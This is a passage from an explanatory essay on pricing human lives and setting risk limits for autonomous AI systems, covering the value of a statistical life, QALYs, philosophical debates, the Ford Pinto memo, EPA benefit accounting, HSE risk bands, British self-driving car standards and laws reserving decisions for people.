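Economists usually answer that they price small risks, not lives. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite. But if a one-in-a-million risk of death were infinitely bad, nobody could justify driving to a concert. A hospital also couldn't choose between two safety measures, because both would have infinite value.

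A better answer to Heinzerling and Ackerman is that every safety budget implies a price. Suppose a second radiologist could check 100,000 X-rays for $1 million and would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. A hospital that declines has refused to pay $10 million to prevent a death, even if no one there calculated that figure. In *Choice Cuts*, a printed debate with Ackerman and Heinzerling, a defender of cost-benefit analysis adds that the method forces people with other agendas "to place their cards on the table".

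The hospital therefore can't avoid trading lives against money, but it may have good reasons to pay more to prevent some deaths than others. Heinzerling and Ackerman point out that a day's skiing, a day's construction work and 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old legal limit carry about the same risk of death. Most people would want the government to deal with the water first, because the people drinking it didn't choose the risk.

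### Somebody in particular dies

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, starts from a common test for public projects. A project passes if the people who gain from it can pay the people who lose enough to leave nobody worse off. Money is no use to the dead, so no payment could compensate someone for being killed, and a project that is certain to kill a known person always fails. The economist E. J. Mishan avoided this result by asking what people would accept for a small *risk* of death, which is a finite sum. Broome objects:

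1. If a project will cause a death, some particular person will die, even if nobody yet knows who.
2. No sum of money would compensate that person.
3. Ignorance of who it is does not reduce what that person loses.
4. So the sums people accept for the risk do not measure the cost of the death.

He illustrates this with a sealed box in which a computer has put the names of those who will die. The project passes as long as the box stays shut, but would fail at once if an official opened it. By the same method, a project that kills a thousand unknown people can look better than one that kills a single known person.

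The X-ray case is uncomfortably similar to the sealed box, because a tumour the software missed is often already visible on the image, and a radiologist could find it for $10.

Mishan's defenders can reply that people accept small risks to themselves for modest gains. Millions of people drive across town to save a few dollars, knowing that some drivers will die. If that is reasonable, a hospital can reasonably make the same kind of trade for its patients, at least when the patients also get the benefit. Opening every box costs $1 million per 100,000 X-rays, and the patients might prefer to spend that money on something else.

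Broome does not claim that such trades are always wrong, or that life is infinitely valuable. He compares money to roses: no number of roses could compensate someone for a major loss, but this only shows that roses are a poor measure of such losses. In *How to value a person's life* (2022), he values a risk of death by multiplying how bad the death would be by its probability, so a 1-in-10,000 risk is exactly 1/10,000 as bad as death. He measures the badness of death by the wellbeing the person would have had, and treats fairness as a separate question.

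For a risk as small as 1 in 62,500, spread evenly over all patients, willingness to pay is nearly proportional to the risk, so Broome's point makes little difference to the sum. It matters much more if the hospital could identify the people at risk. If the software's misses fell mainly on patients with one rare lung disease, for example, a hospital that priced the average patient's risk would be exploiting ignorance that it could easily remove.

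### Poorer people would count for less

A third complaint is about income:

1. People with less money will pay less to reduce the same risk.
2. The VSL measures what people will pay.
3. So a death counts for less if the person who dies is poor.

In 1995 this caused a dispute at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *The value of life in the social cost of carbon* recounts that one chapter of the panel's report gave lower values for deaths in poor countries. David Pearce, the author responsible, explained that the chapter reported "actual studies in different countries". After months of argument, the panel changed the summary for policymakers but left the chapter as it was. Pearce was probably right about what people would pay, but that does not make the deaths less bad. Broome explains that a dollar matters more to a poor person, so analysts should adjust for this before adding up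 what different people would pay.

Most governments use one value for everyone in the country, which is simpler and treats people equally but creates some inconsistencies. Suppose a safety feature adds $1,000 to the price of a car and removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At $14.2 million per life, the feature is worth $1,420, so a regulator would require it. If willingness to pay rises in line with income, a buyer on half the average income would pay only $710 for the feature, but the regulation makes them spend $1,000. Economists justified the VSL by appealing to people's own choices, and here the regulator overrides them. This problem disappears if someone else pays for the feature. American officials also raise the VSL as the country gets richer, even though they don't adjust it for differences in income between people.

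For an AI company that sells the same X-ray software abroad, using local values of life may have little effect on the break-even error rate. If incomes in a country are a tenth of American incomes, the VSL may be a tenth as large, but a local radiologist may also cost a tenth as much, so the break-even rate would stay the same. It rises tenfold only if a reading costs as much there as in America.

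### Disabled people and QALYs

QALYs avoid the problem of income but create another:

1. A year in worse health counts as less than one QALY.
2. Many disabled people have a lower score for their health, and treatment for some other illness will not change it.
3. So saving a disabled person's life produces fewer QALYs than saving a non-disabled person's life for the same number of years.

Suppose a treatment for pneumonia gives two patients ten more years each. One has a health score of 0.9 and the other, who uses a wheelchair, has 0.6. The treatment gains 9 QALYs for the first patient and 6 for the second. At $50,000 per QALY, a health service would pay up to $450,000 for the first patient and $300,000 for the second.

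The same thing happens to the rule for letting software act alone. In the earlier calculation, each patient who died of a missed abnormality lost ten QALYs, and the break-even rate was 100 misses per 100,000 cleared X-rays. If those ten years had been lived at a score of 0.6, the rate would be 167. A hospital that followed this calculation would let less accurate software work unsupervised in a clinic for disabled patients than in other clinics.

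Defenders of the QALY usually reply that treating a disability counts as a benefit only because living with it scores lower. If a year in a wheelchair counted the same as a year in full health, restoring the ability to walk would count as no benefit. Broome agrees that saving the healthier patient does more good, but thinks it would be unfair to choose patients on that basis. Disabled people might dispute that it does more good, because the scores usually come from surveys of the general public, and people who live with a condition often rate it less badly than people who imagine it.

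American law limits the use of QALYs without banning them. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, because it thought the plan discriminated against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, which insures older and disabled people, to use a threshold price per QALY to decide what to cover. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services forbids organisations that receive the department's funding to limit a disabled person's treatment by using a measure that gives less value to extending life because of disability. An American hospital that set a weaker standard of review for disabled patients, as in the example above, could well break that rule.

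Health economists have proposed several alternatives:

- *Equal value of life years gained* counts every added year of life the same, whatever the patient's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses American drug prices, reports it alongside the QALY. Its weakness is that a drug that adds ten years in good health scores no better than one that adds ten years in poor health.
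- *Health years in total* adds up extra years and improvements in health separately, so the better of those two drugs gets a higher score. Thresholds designed for QALYs don't carry over to it.
- *Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness* gives more weight to an improvement when the patient starts in worse health. Someone has to decide how much more.

The hospital can avoid the problem more easily by using the same value for every patient when it sets the error rate, and using health scores only to choose between treatments.

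### Do the numbers count?

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), Taurek imagined a drug that can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin. One of his arguments is:

1. David would lose as much by dying as any of the five would.
2. Losses to different people do not add up to a greater loss, because nobody suffers the total.
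3. So the deaths of the five would not be worse than David's, and their number is no reason to save them.

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* notes that Taurek's view seems to mean tossing a coin even to decide between saving David and saving five million people. The view would also undermine every calculation of expected loss, since each adds up harms to different people.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies to Taurek that we already add up suffering within one life. A person can sensibly judge fifty minor headaches worse than one migraine. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with fifty, although nobody feels all of it. Taurek also argues that because David may save himself, anyone else may save him too. Parfit answers that people may give priority to *their own* lives, but a stranger who saves David is not saving his own. Taurek thinks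 a coin toss shows equal concern for everyone, but Parfit thinks saving the five does, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more.

Parfit's reply is convincing when the harms are equal, as when one program misses 80 tumours and another misses 20. It's less clear how to weigh one large harm against many tiny ones. At $14.2 million per death and $20 per hour, saving two minutes for each of 21 million taxi passengers has about the same value as preventing one death. Many people would refuse to let one person die for that. Parfit allows that they could refuse without agreeing with Taurek. They could hold that preventing a great harm to one person is more urgent than preventing any number of trivial ones, and still count numbers when the harms are equal. But he doubts that most people believe this. Few would save one person with arthritis from going blind if they could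 instead save any number of blind people from arthritis. They may care instead about helping whoever would be worst off.

### The Ford Pinto memo

According to a famous story, Ford calculated in the 1970s that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair to the fuel tank of its Pinto, and so let people die. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the case notorious, and Mother Jones also printed the calculation from an internal Ford memo:

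| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The figures are real, but the story about them is largely wrong. The law professor Gary Schwartz re-examined the memo in 1991. According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, it concerned American vehicles in general, not Pintos specifically, and fires after rollovers rather than rear-end crashes. Ford wrote it for federal regulators considering a new safety standard. It did not cover lawsuits, and it put a value on a life because the regulators did. Later retellings changed the details to fit the popular story. One version, reproduced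 in The Spokesman-Review, presents the costs as those of modifying the Pinto and the $200,000 as an out-of-court settlement.

None of this shows that the Pinto was safe. Mother Jones also reported that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank ruptured easily in rear-end collisions and sold the car anyway, and that accusation does not depend on the memo.

The memo's price for a life was a bigger problem than its use of a price, though critics often cite it as proof that nobody should price a life. The regulators had based their $200,000 figure mostly on the victim's lost earnings, the method that Schelling had criticised in 1968. With the other figures unchanged, the standard would have been worth its cost at any value above about $689,000 per death. Today's American VSL is very roughly $2 million in 1973 prices, and at that value the benefits in Ford's own table would have exceeded the costs.

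### When a price is needed

A price is needed only for some decisions about autonomy. Let *D* be the number of extra deaths expected if the system acts alone, *S* the money it saves, and *V* the value of preventing a death. The system should act alone when

*S* > *VD*.

If the system saves lives, *D* is negative, and if it costs money, *S* is negative. There are four possible cases.

| | Acting alone saves money | Acting alone costs money |
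|---|---|---|
| **Fewer deaths** | Let it act alone, whatever *V* is | Depends on *V* |
| **More deaths** | Depends on *V* | Keep review, whatever *V* is |

Trading safety for convenience requires a price on life, just as trading safety for money does. No price is needed to choose a driverless taxi that kills fewer people than the drivers it replaces and charges the same fare. But if the taxi is allowed to drive faster so that passengers arrive two minutes earlier, somebody must decide how much risk those minutes are worth.

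*Comparing lives with lives.* Some systems prevent some deaths and cause others, and then the total number of deaths may be enough to decide. In the X-ray example, dropping the radiologist's review of 100,000 cleared X-rays leads to 1.6 deaths but frees the radiologist to read 100,000 other X-rays. If those come from a backlog, the hospital has to ask whether earlier reports would prevent more than 1.6 deaths, or one for every 62,500 X-rays. That medical question may be hard to answer, but it doesn't require a price on life. If the hospital dismisses the radiologist instead, it is trading lives for money and needs a price again.

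Counting lives still involves moral choices. The hospital has to reject Taurek's view, and if the patients in the backlog are much younger, it has to decide whether to count deaths or years of life. If the people who gain are not the people who lose, it also has to consider consent and compensation.

*Asking how high the price must be.* People who disagree about the value of a life can still agree on a decision if their values are all above or all below the break-even figure, such as the hospital's $625,000 or Ford's $689,000. The method fails when the break-even figure falls between their values. If review cost $12 million per death prevented, Banzhaf's central estimate and the Department of Transportation's value would lead to different decisions.

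*Ranking by cost per death avoided.* The cost of preventing a death can also guide an organisation with a fixed safety budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital could also have pharmacists check an AI system's drug doses, at $200,000 per death prevented. It should fund that before the X-ray review, then fund other measures in order of cost per death prevented until the money runs out. The hospital doesn't need to put a price on a life to do this, although whoever set the budget has implied one.

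Rankings of this kind can mislead. Heinzerling and Ackerman discuss a study in which the cost of saving a year of life ranged from nothing to $99 billion. Later work used its data to claim that America could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money, and the economist John Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". But Heinzerling and Ackerman found that the government had never proposed the paper-mill controls in their extract from the study, including the one that cost $99 billion, so there was no spending on those controls to redirect.

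*Asking citizens.* People may want different things as citizens than as customers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a wilderness, yet planned to ski there if it opened. Prices based on what people buy would reflect their skiing but not their opposition. The philosopher Henry Richardson argues that pricing treats preferences as fixed, whereas people who discuss a question may learn something and change their minds. The Regulatory Review's *The Long-Term Value of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) defends willingness to pay by arguing that governments use it to value every other benefit of a policy, so they can't easily abandon it for deaths alone.

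England's NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002, in which 30 members of the public debated questions such as whether a patient's age should affect treatment decisions. A hospital could similarly ask a panel of patients to choose between two arrangements. In one, a radiologist reads every X-ray and reports take five weeks. In the other, software clears those it classifies as normal, reports take two days, and 1.6 more people in every 100,000 die of a missed abnormality. The panel would not have to put a price on a life, and it could take account of fairness and trust. However, its answer might depend on the wording of the options, and a second panel might choose differently.

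### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

Deciding without a price works badly when only one side of the comparison is left unpriced. In January 2026 the EPA issued new limits on the nitrogen oxides that gas turbines may emit. These gases help form ozone and fine particles, which damage health. For years the agency had estimated the deaths and illnesses that such rules would prevent and valued them in dollars. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) said the agency would stop doing so for both pollutants until it was "confident enough in the modeling".

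The EPA explained that its past figures gave "a false sense of precision". It had often used a national average for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution, although the true benefit depends on the weather, air chemistry and how many people live nearby. It also considers the effects of low concentrations especially uncertain, and more places now have fairly clean air. An agency spokesperson told Axios that the EPA still considers health effects even if it does not put a dollar value on them.

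Critics reply that a benefit without a price tends to count as zero when the costs are in dollars. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that the assessment is unbalanced because only companies' costs now appear as numbers. Kip Viscusi, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*, called a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented". According to the same article, the EPA had estimated under President Biden that a rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

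The turbine analysis is an example. The EPA tightened the limits for some turbines, at a cost of $19.4 million, and relaxed them for certain large, efficient ones, which saves their operators $53 million to $106 million, mostly in fuel. The analysis therefore shows a net saving of $34 million to $87 million (all figures are present values at a 3% discount rate). It describes the health effects of both changes only in words, including the harm from the extra nitrogen oxides that the efficient turbines emit.

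Even without a precise model, the EPA could have asked how many deaths would cancel out the saving from the relaxed limits. At $14.2 million per death, it would take about four deaths over the turbines' 30-year lives to cancel the lower estimate of the saving, and seven or eight to cancel the higher one. (The numbers would be somewhat larger if later deaths were discounted like the fuel.) Officials could then have judged whether that many deaths were likely.

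The health benefits are uncertain, but the EPA was also unsure how many of the efficient turbines companies would build. It assumed two to four every five years and gave a range for the savings. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency could also publish a range for the health benefits, as it has done before.

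## Upper limits on risk and decisions reserved for people

Suppose a warehouse robot works faster if it never has to wait for a technician's permission to move. Letting it move without permission saves the company $3 million a year, but gives the one technician who services the robot a 1-in-100 chance of being killed each year. At $14.2 million per death, the expected loss is $142,000 a year, so the benefit is about 21 times the cost. Most people would still forbid this, as would a British safety inspector.

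Regulators deal with such cases by adding a *risk limit*, a level of risk that nobody may face whatever the benefits. The rule in the previous section was that a system should act alone when the money it saves, *S*, exceeds the number of extra deaths, *D*, times the value of preventing one, *V*. With a risk limit *R*, there are two conditions:

*S* > *VD*, and *r*ᵢ ≤ *R* for every person *i*,

where *r*ᵢ is that person's own risk of death.

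The second condition is needed because expected loss ignores how a risk is distributed. A 1-in-100 risk to one technician counts the same as a one-in-a-million risk to each of 10,000 people. The VSL is also a price for small risks, so it is a poor guide to large ones. The company that wants the change usually does the calculation. It can inflate the savings to pass a cost-benefit test, but inflating them doesn't help it meet a limit on risk.

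Limits can also waste money. Suppose the technician's annual risk of death is 1 in 900 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If meeting the limit costs $10 million a year, the company spends that to prevent one death every 9,000 years. With $10 million, the hospital in the earlier example could prevent 16 deaths by having radiologists check X-rays. Regulators have tried several ways of choosing the level of a limit.

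### What people already accept

The American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in a 1969 paper that society had already revealed which risks it would accept. He estimated the death rate and benefit of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, and plotted one against the other. Kates and Kasperson (1983), in *Comparative risk analysis of technological hazards (a review)*, date the comparative study of technological risks to his paper.

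Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. A regulator could use these results to set limits. For example, the limit on a robotaxi's risk to cyclists should be far lower than the limit on its risk to passengers, because cyclists have not chosen to share the road with it.

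Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran the analysis with Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk could not be constant. The involuntary curve also had only four points, for cars, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had given natural hazards no benefit and placed them arbitrarily on the benefit axis. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen show that another equally simple method gives $100.

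Another problem is that the list of involuntary risks includes cars. Driving is voluntary for someone who could take the train, but much less so for someone whose only job is 30 miles away.

Otway and Cohen also doubt that past behaviour is a good guide to what people will accept in future. People act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, but accident statistics record only the actual risks. Starr had noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, but incomes also rose about fourfold over the same period, so more people could afford cars. Starr qualified his results, and the factor of 1,000 is best treated as a historical guess. The weaker claim, that people tolerate more risk when they choose it and feel in control, is much more plausible.

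### What people say they would accept

Researchers can survey people about a technology before it has a track record. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, questioned 499 residents of Tianjin in China. According to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, a randomly chosen half judged self-driving cars and the other half judged human-driven ones. They rated various death rates as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. The researchers fitted a curve for each kind of car and found that, for the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

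Liu and his colleagues used this to define three bands of risk. A self-driving car less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable. One four to five times as safe, preventing 75% to 80% of deaths, would be tolerable. One about a hundred times as safe as current traffic would be broadly acceptable. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would put it in the tolerable band if deaths fell by as much, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

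The answers about human drivers suggest that people may not have meant these figures literally. Half the respondents accepted self-driving cars only at a death rate 350 times lower than the world's current rate, or about 1 death a year per 2 million people. If human-driven cars may be four to five times as dangerous as that, half the respondents would also reject human-driven cars unless they were 70 to 90 times as safe as today's. Presumably many of them travel by car anyway. The sample was also one of convenience, in a single city, and Liu called the results "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*

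Later surveys confirm that people demand more of machines, and suggest some reasons. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving highly demanded a safer car. That would be reasonable if their ratings were accurate, but most of them must be overrating themselves.

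The third study tried to correct this overconfidence. Some participants read that most people overrate their own abilities, and then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, versus the 73rd for the other participants. They became less demanding of human taxi drivers but not measurably less demanding of self-driving cars, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, used data from a national survey of Americans to test whether people who think their neighbours drive badly are more likely to welcome a machine driver. Worry about local driving was associated with a slightly better opinion of AI as a driver but also with less enthusiasm for AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

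British respondents were less demanding than those in Tianjin, though the questions differed. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 37% were willing to use a self-driving car as safe as a competent and careful driver. That rose to 57% if the car was slightly safer, and to about three in four if it was much safer.

These surveys help a company learn who will buy a ride, but they are much less useful for setting a legal limit. Anyone who doesn't want to ride in a robotaxi can decline, and that alone is no reason to forbid it to others. Pedestrians and cyclists can't avoid sharing the road with robotaxis, but a study that Rafe and Das cite found that they viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

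### Limits from aviation and industry

American and European aviation regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. They based the number on past accident rates. Serious accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in every 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in every billion hours.

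The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to one type of failure. People sometimes apply it to a whole AI system, which is a hundred times as strict. At 25 miles per hour, for example, average American drivers cause about 270 deaths per billion hours. A self-driving car limited to one fatal failure of any type per billion hours would have to be about 270 times as safe as those drivers. If it were allowed the airliner's total of 100 per billion hours, it would have to be only 2.7 times as safe.

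Nobody can test such a limit directly. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts and the chance that independent backups fail together. The method works for pumps and wiring. Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure probability for software. They require a more rigorous development process when a fault would be more serious. A neural network is even harder to assess because it has no list of parts with known failure rates.

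The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, uses limits on each person's yearly risk of death. It developed them for nuclear power stations and later applied them to other industries.

| Yearly risk of death | Band | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
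| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more |

The duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" requires an operator to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death. Suppose a check on an AI system costs £5 million for each death it prevents, and the official value of preventing a death is £2 million. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must keep the check, because its cost is below the £6 million limit. No fixed multiple applies, though British regulators have suggested figures from 2 to 10. Applying the duty still involves putting a price on life, but it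 favours safety when costs and benefits are close.

In the X-ray example, a patient's risk band depends on how many X-rays they have in a year. Without a radiologist's check, each X-ray carried a 1-in-62,500 risk of death from a miss. Someone who has one X-ray a year is in the tolerable band, so the hospital must ask whether a check is reasonably practicable. Someone who has seven has an annual risk above 1 in 10,000, which is in the unacceptable band, even though the risk per X-ray is the same.

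A limit taken from another industry may also be far too high. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly 1 in 42,000 of the population. A self-driving fleet that exposed everyone to the HSE's maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 would kill about 6,700 people a year.

### One in a million, a billion times

Even if a system's risk of death is only one in a million per use, it will kill about 1,000 people a year if people use it a billion times a year. Spreading those uses over more people lowers the average risk per person but doesn't change the number of deaths.

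| People using it | Uses per person a year | Each person's yearly risk | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

By the HSE's limits for the public, the system in the top row is on the edge of being broadly acceptable, and the one in the bottom row poses ten times the maximum tolerable risk. A limit on individual risk protects heavy users but doesn't restrict the total risk. A limit on risk per use restricts neither individual nor total risk, because it doesn't depend on how many uses there are.

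People also struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, as Zeckhauser and Viscusi note in *Risk within reason*. If these were the risks of death each time an AI system was used, a billion uses a year would lead to 100 deaths at the lower risk and 10,000 at the higher.

A regulator could limit total deaths instead. With a billion uses a year, a limit of ten deaths a year would require a risk of no more than 1 in 100 million per use. But this penalises widely used systems. If the same billion tasks would otherwise have caused 3,000 deaths, a system that causes 1,000 saves 2,000 people, yet a cap of ten would keep it off the market. Companies could also avoid a cap by splitting into smaller ones, each with its own allowance. It makes more sense to compare total deaths with the number expected without the system, and to limit each person's risk separately.

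A limit on total deaths per year treats 1,000 accidents that each kill one person the same as one disaster that kills 1,000. The HSE therefore sets an additional limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. AI companies also set separate thresholds for catastrophic risks.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

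A regulator can require a machine to do as well as a good human instead of setting a numerical limit on risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The draft principles, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the standard that the cars must be as safe as such drivers, without requiring them to be safer.

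The "careful and competent" standard is stricter than matching the average driver. Britain's Law Commissions had considered that weaker standard, as well as a stronger one of matching a driver who never causes an accident. In an earlier government consultation on "careful and competent", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

The draft has ten principles, mostly about how a self-driving car should behave. It should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, drive predictably and stay within the conditions it was designed for. Examiners can test much of this. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already adapted its assessment framework to self-driving cars, and the Dutch vehicle authority compares these cars with drivers good enough to train as examiners.

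The draft contains no numerical target. Some people had suggested one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as the safest few per cent. The department gives several reasons for refusing:

- Britain has no self-driving cars in use on a large scale, so the data would be too few to show whether a car met the target.
- Crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.
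- Crash figures arrive only after the cars are on the road, too late for the decision to authorise them.
- A target set too high would delay the benefits.

The point about data is correct for deaths. British drivers cover about 330 billion miles a year, with about 1,600 deaths. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive more than 600 million miles without a death to show that it matched the average driver, and even more to show that it matched a careful one. Waymo's cars have driven less than half that distance worldwide without a human driver.

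It is much weaker for serious injuries. Nearly 30,000 people a year are killed or seriously injured on British roads, so about 33 million miles without such a casualty would show that a fleet was no worse than average. A thousand taxis, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover that in ten months. It would take longer if there were any casualties, or if the taxis were compared with careful drivers, but still only a few years.

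The case for a number is that a car might pass every behavioural test and still have a rare, fatal fault. Without a number set in advance, it's also hard to know when to withdraw permission, which was the weakness of Utah's prescription pilot. The phrase "careful and competent" is also vague. People in the department's workshops found it ambiguous, and Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, whose study for the department examined public attitudes to the standard, recommend detailed outcome measures.

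Both sides can have what they need at different times. Before authorisation, most of what anyone can test is how the cars behave. Afterwards, the government must publish a yearly report on whether the cars meet the standard and make the roads safer, which requires counting crashes. It could decide now, before companies have invested in large fleets, what injury rate would trigger an investigation.

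Some critics object to using human drivers as the standard at all. In the Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, several respondents argued that the public expects much more of machines, as it does of trains and aircraft. Others said a higher standard would delay the introduction of self-driving cars, and companies said nobody had defined a measurable one. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, supports both the "careful and competent" standard and the choice of behaviours over numbers, but asks for more guidance on what the principles mean.

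The sixth principle sets a different kind of limit by requiring self-driving cars to improve road safety for everyone while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars halve total road deaths from 1,600 to 800 but raise deaths among cyclists from 80 to 90. They would pass a test based on total deaths but fail the standard in the department's explanation, that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. The draft principle itself forbids only a *disproportionate* increase, and ten more cyclist deaths might not count as disproportionate when total deaths fall by 800. The final version should make clear which standard applies.

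The law firm Stewarts also found the draft's wording weak. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, report that the firm wanted cars to take active steps to minimise risk, not just "seek to" minimise it. The firm also thought that being "considerate around" vulnerable people was a lower standard than driving carefully and competently.

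The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the National Law Review. The department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. Meanwhile, passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since September, but with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

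### Decisions the law reserves for people

Every limit described so far would let a machine act alone if it were safe enough, but some laws require a person to be involved no matter how few mistakes the machine makes.

*Data protection.* Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender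 relies on it heavily. Britain has since loosened its own version of the rule and now allows most such decisions as long as people can challenge them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act doesn't usually require a person to check each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

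In administrative law, an official who is given a power by statute generally can't pass it to someone else without permission, and must be willing to consider the individual case. Software that applies one rule to everybody may break both requirements. German law allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A computer may therefore work out a tax bill from a fixed formula, but not decide whether someone's hardship justifies an exception.

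These rules don't always help the citizen. An Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, received a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. The tax office later demanded more interest. In 2018 the Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so it did not bind the tax office.

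No treaty specifically bans weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, though the general laws of war apply to whoever uses them. The American military's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose effects nobody can predict.

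### Do the reasons survive a better machine?

Supporters of these rules usually appeal to accountability, explanation and dignity. All three reasons are harder to defend when a machine makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials decide 5% of disability benefit claims wrongly and software would decide 2% wrongly, with equally serious errors. Requiring officials to decide would then give 3,000 more people the wrong decision in every 100,000 claims, and any reason for the requirement has to justify those extra errors.

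**Accountability.** Someone must answer for a wrong decision, and software can't be punished or dismissed. But the agency that chose the software can pay compensation, reopen cases and answer to Parliament, even if officials don't check every claim. Adding a person may make responsibility less clear. A British law of 2018 requires insurers to compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, whether or not anyone was negligent. Anthony Gold's article argues that a safety driver's presence appears to rule out this simpler route, because the law covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. An injured cyclist might have to prove that someone was at fault.

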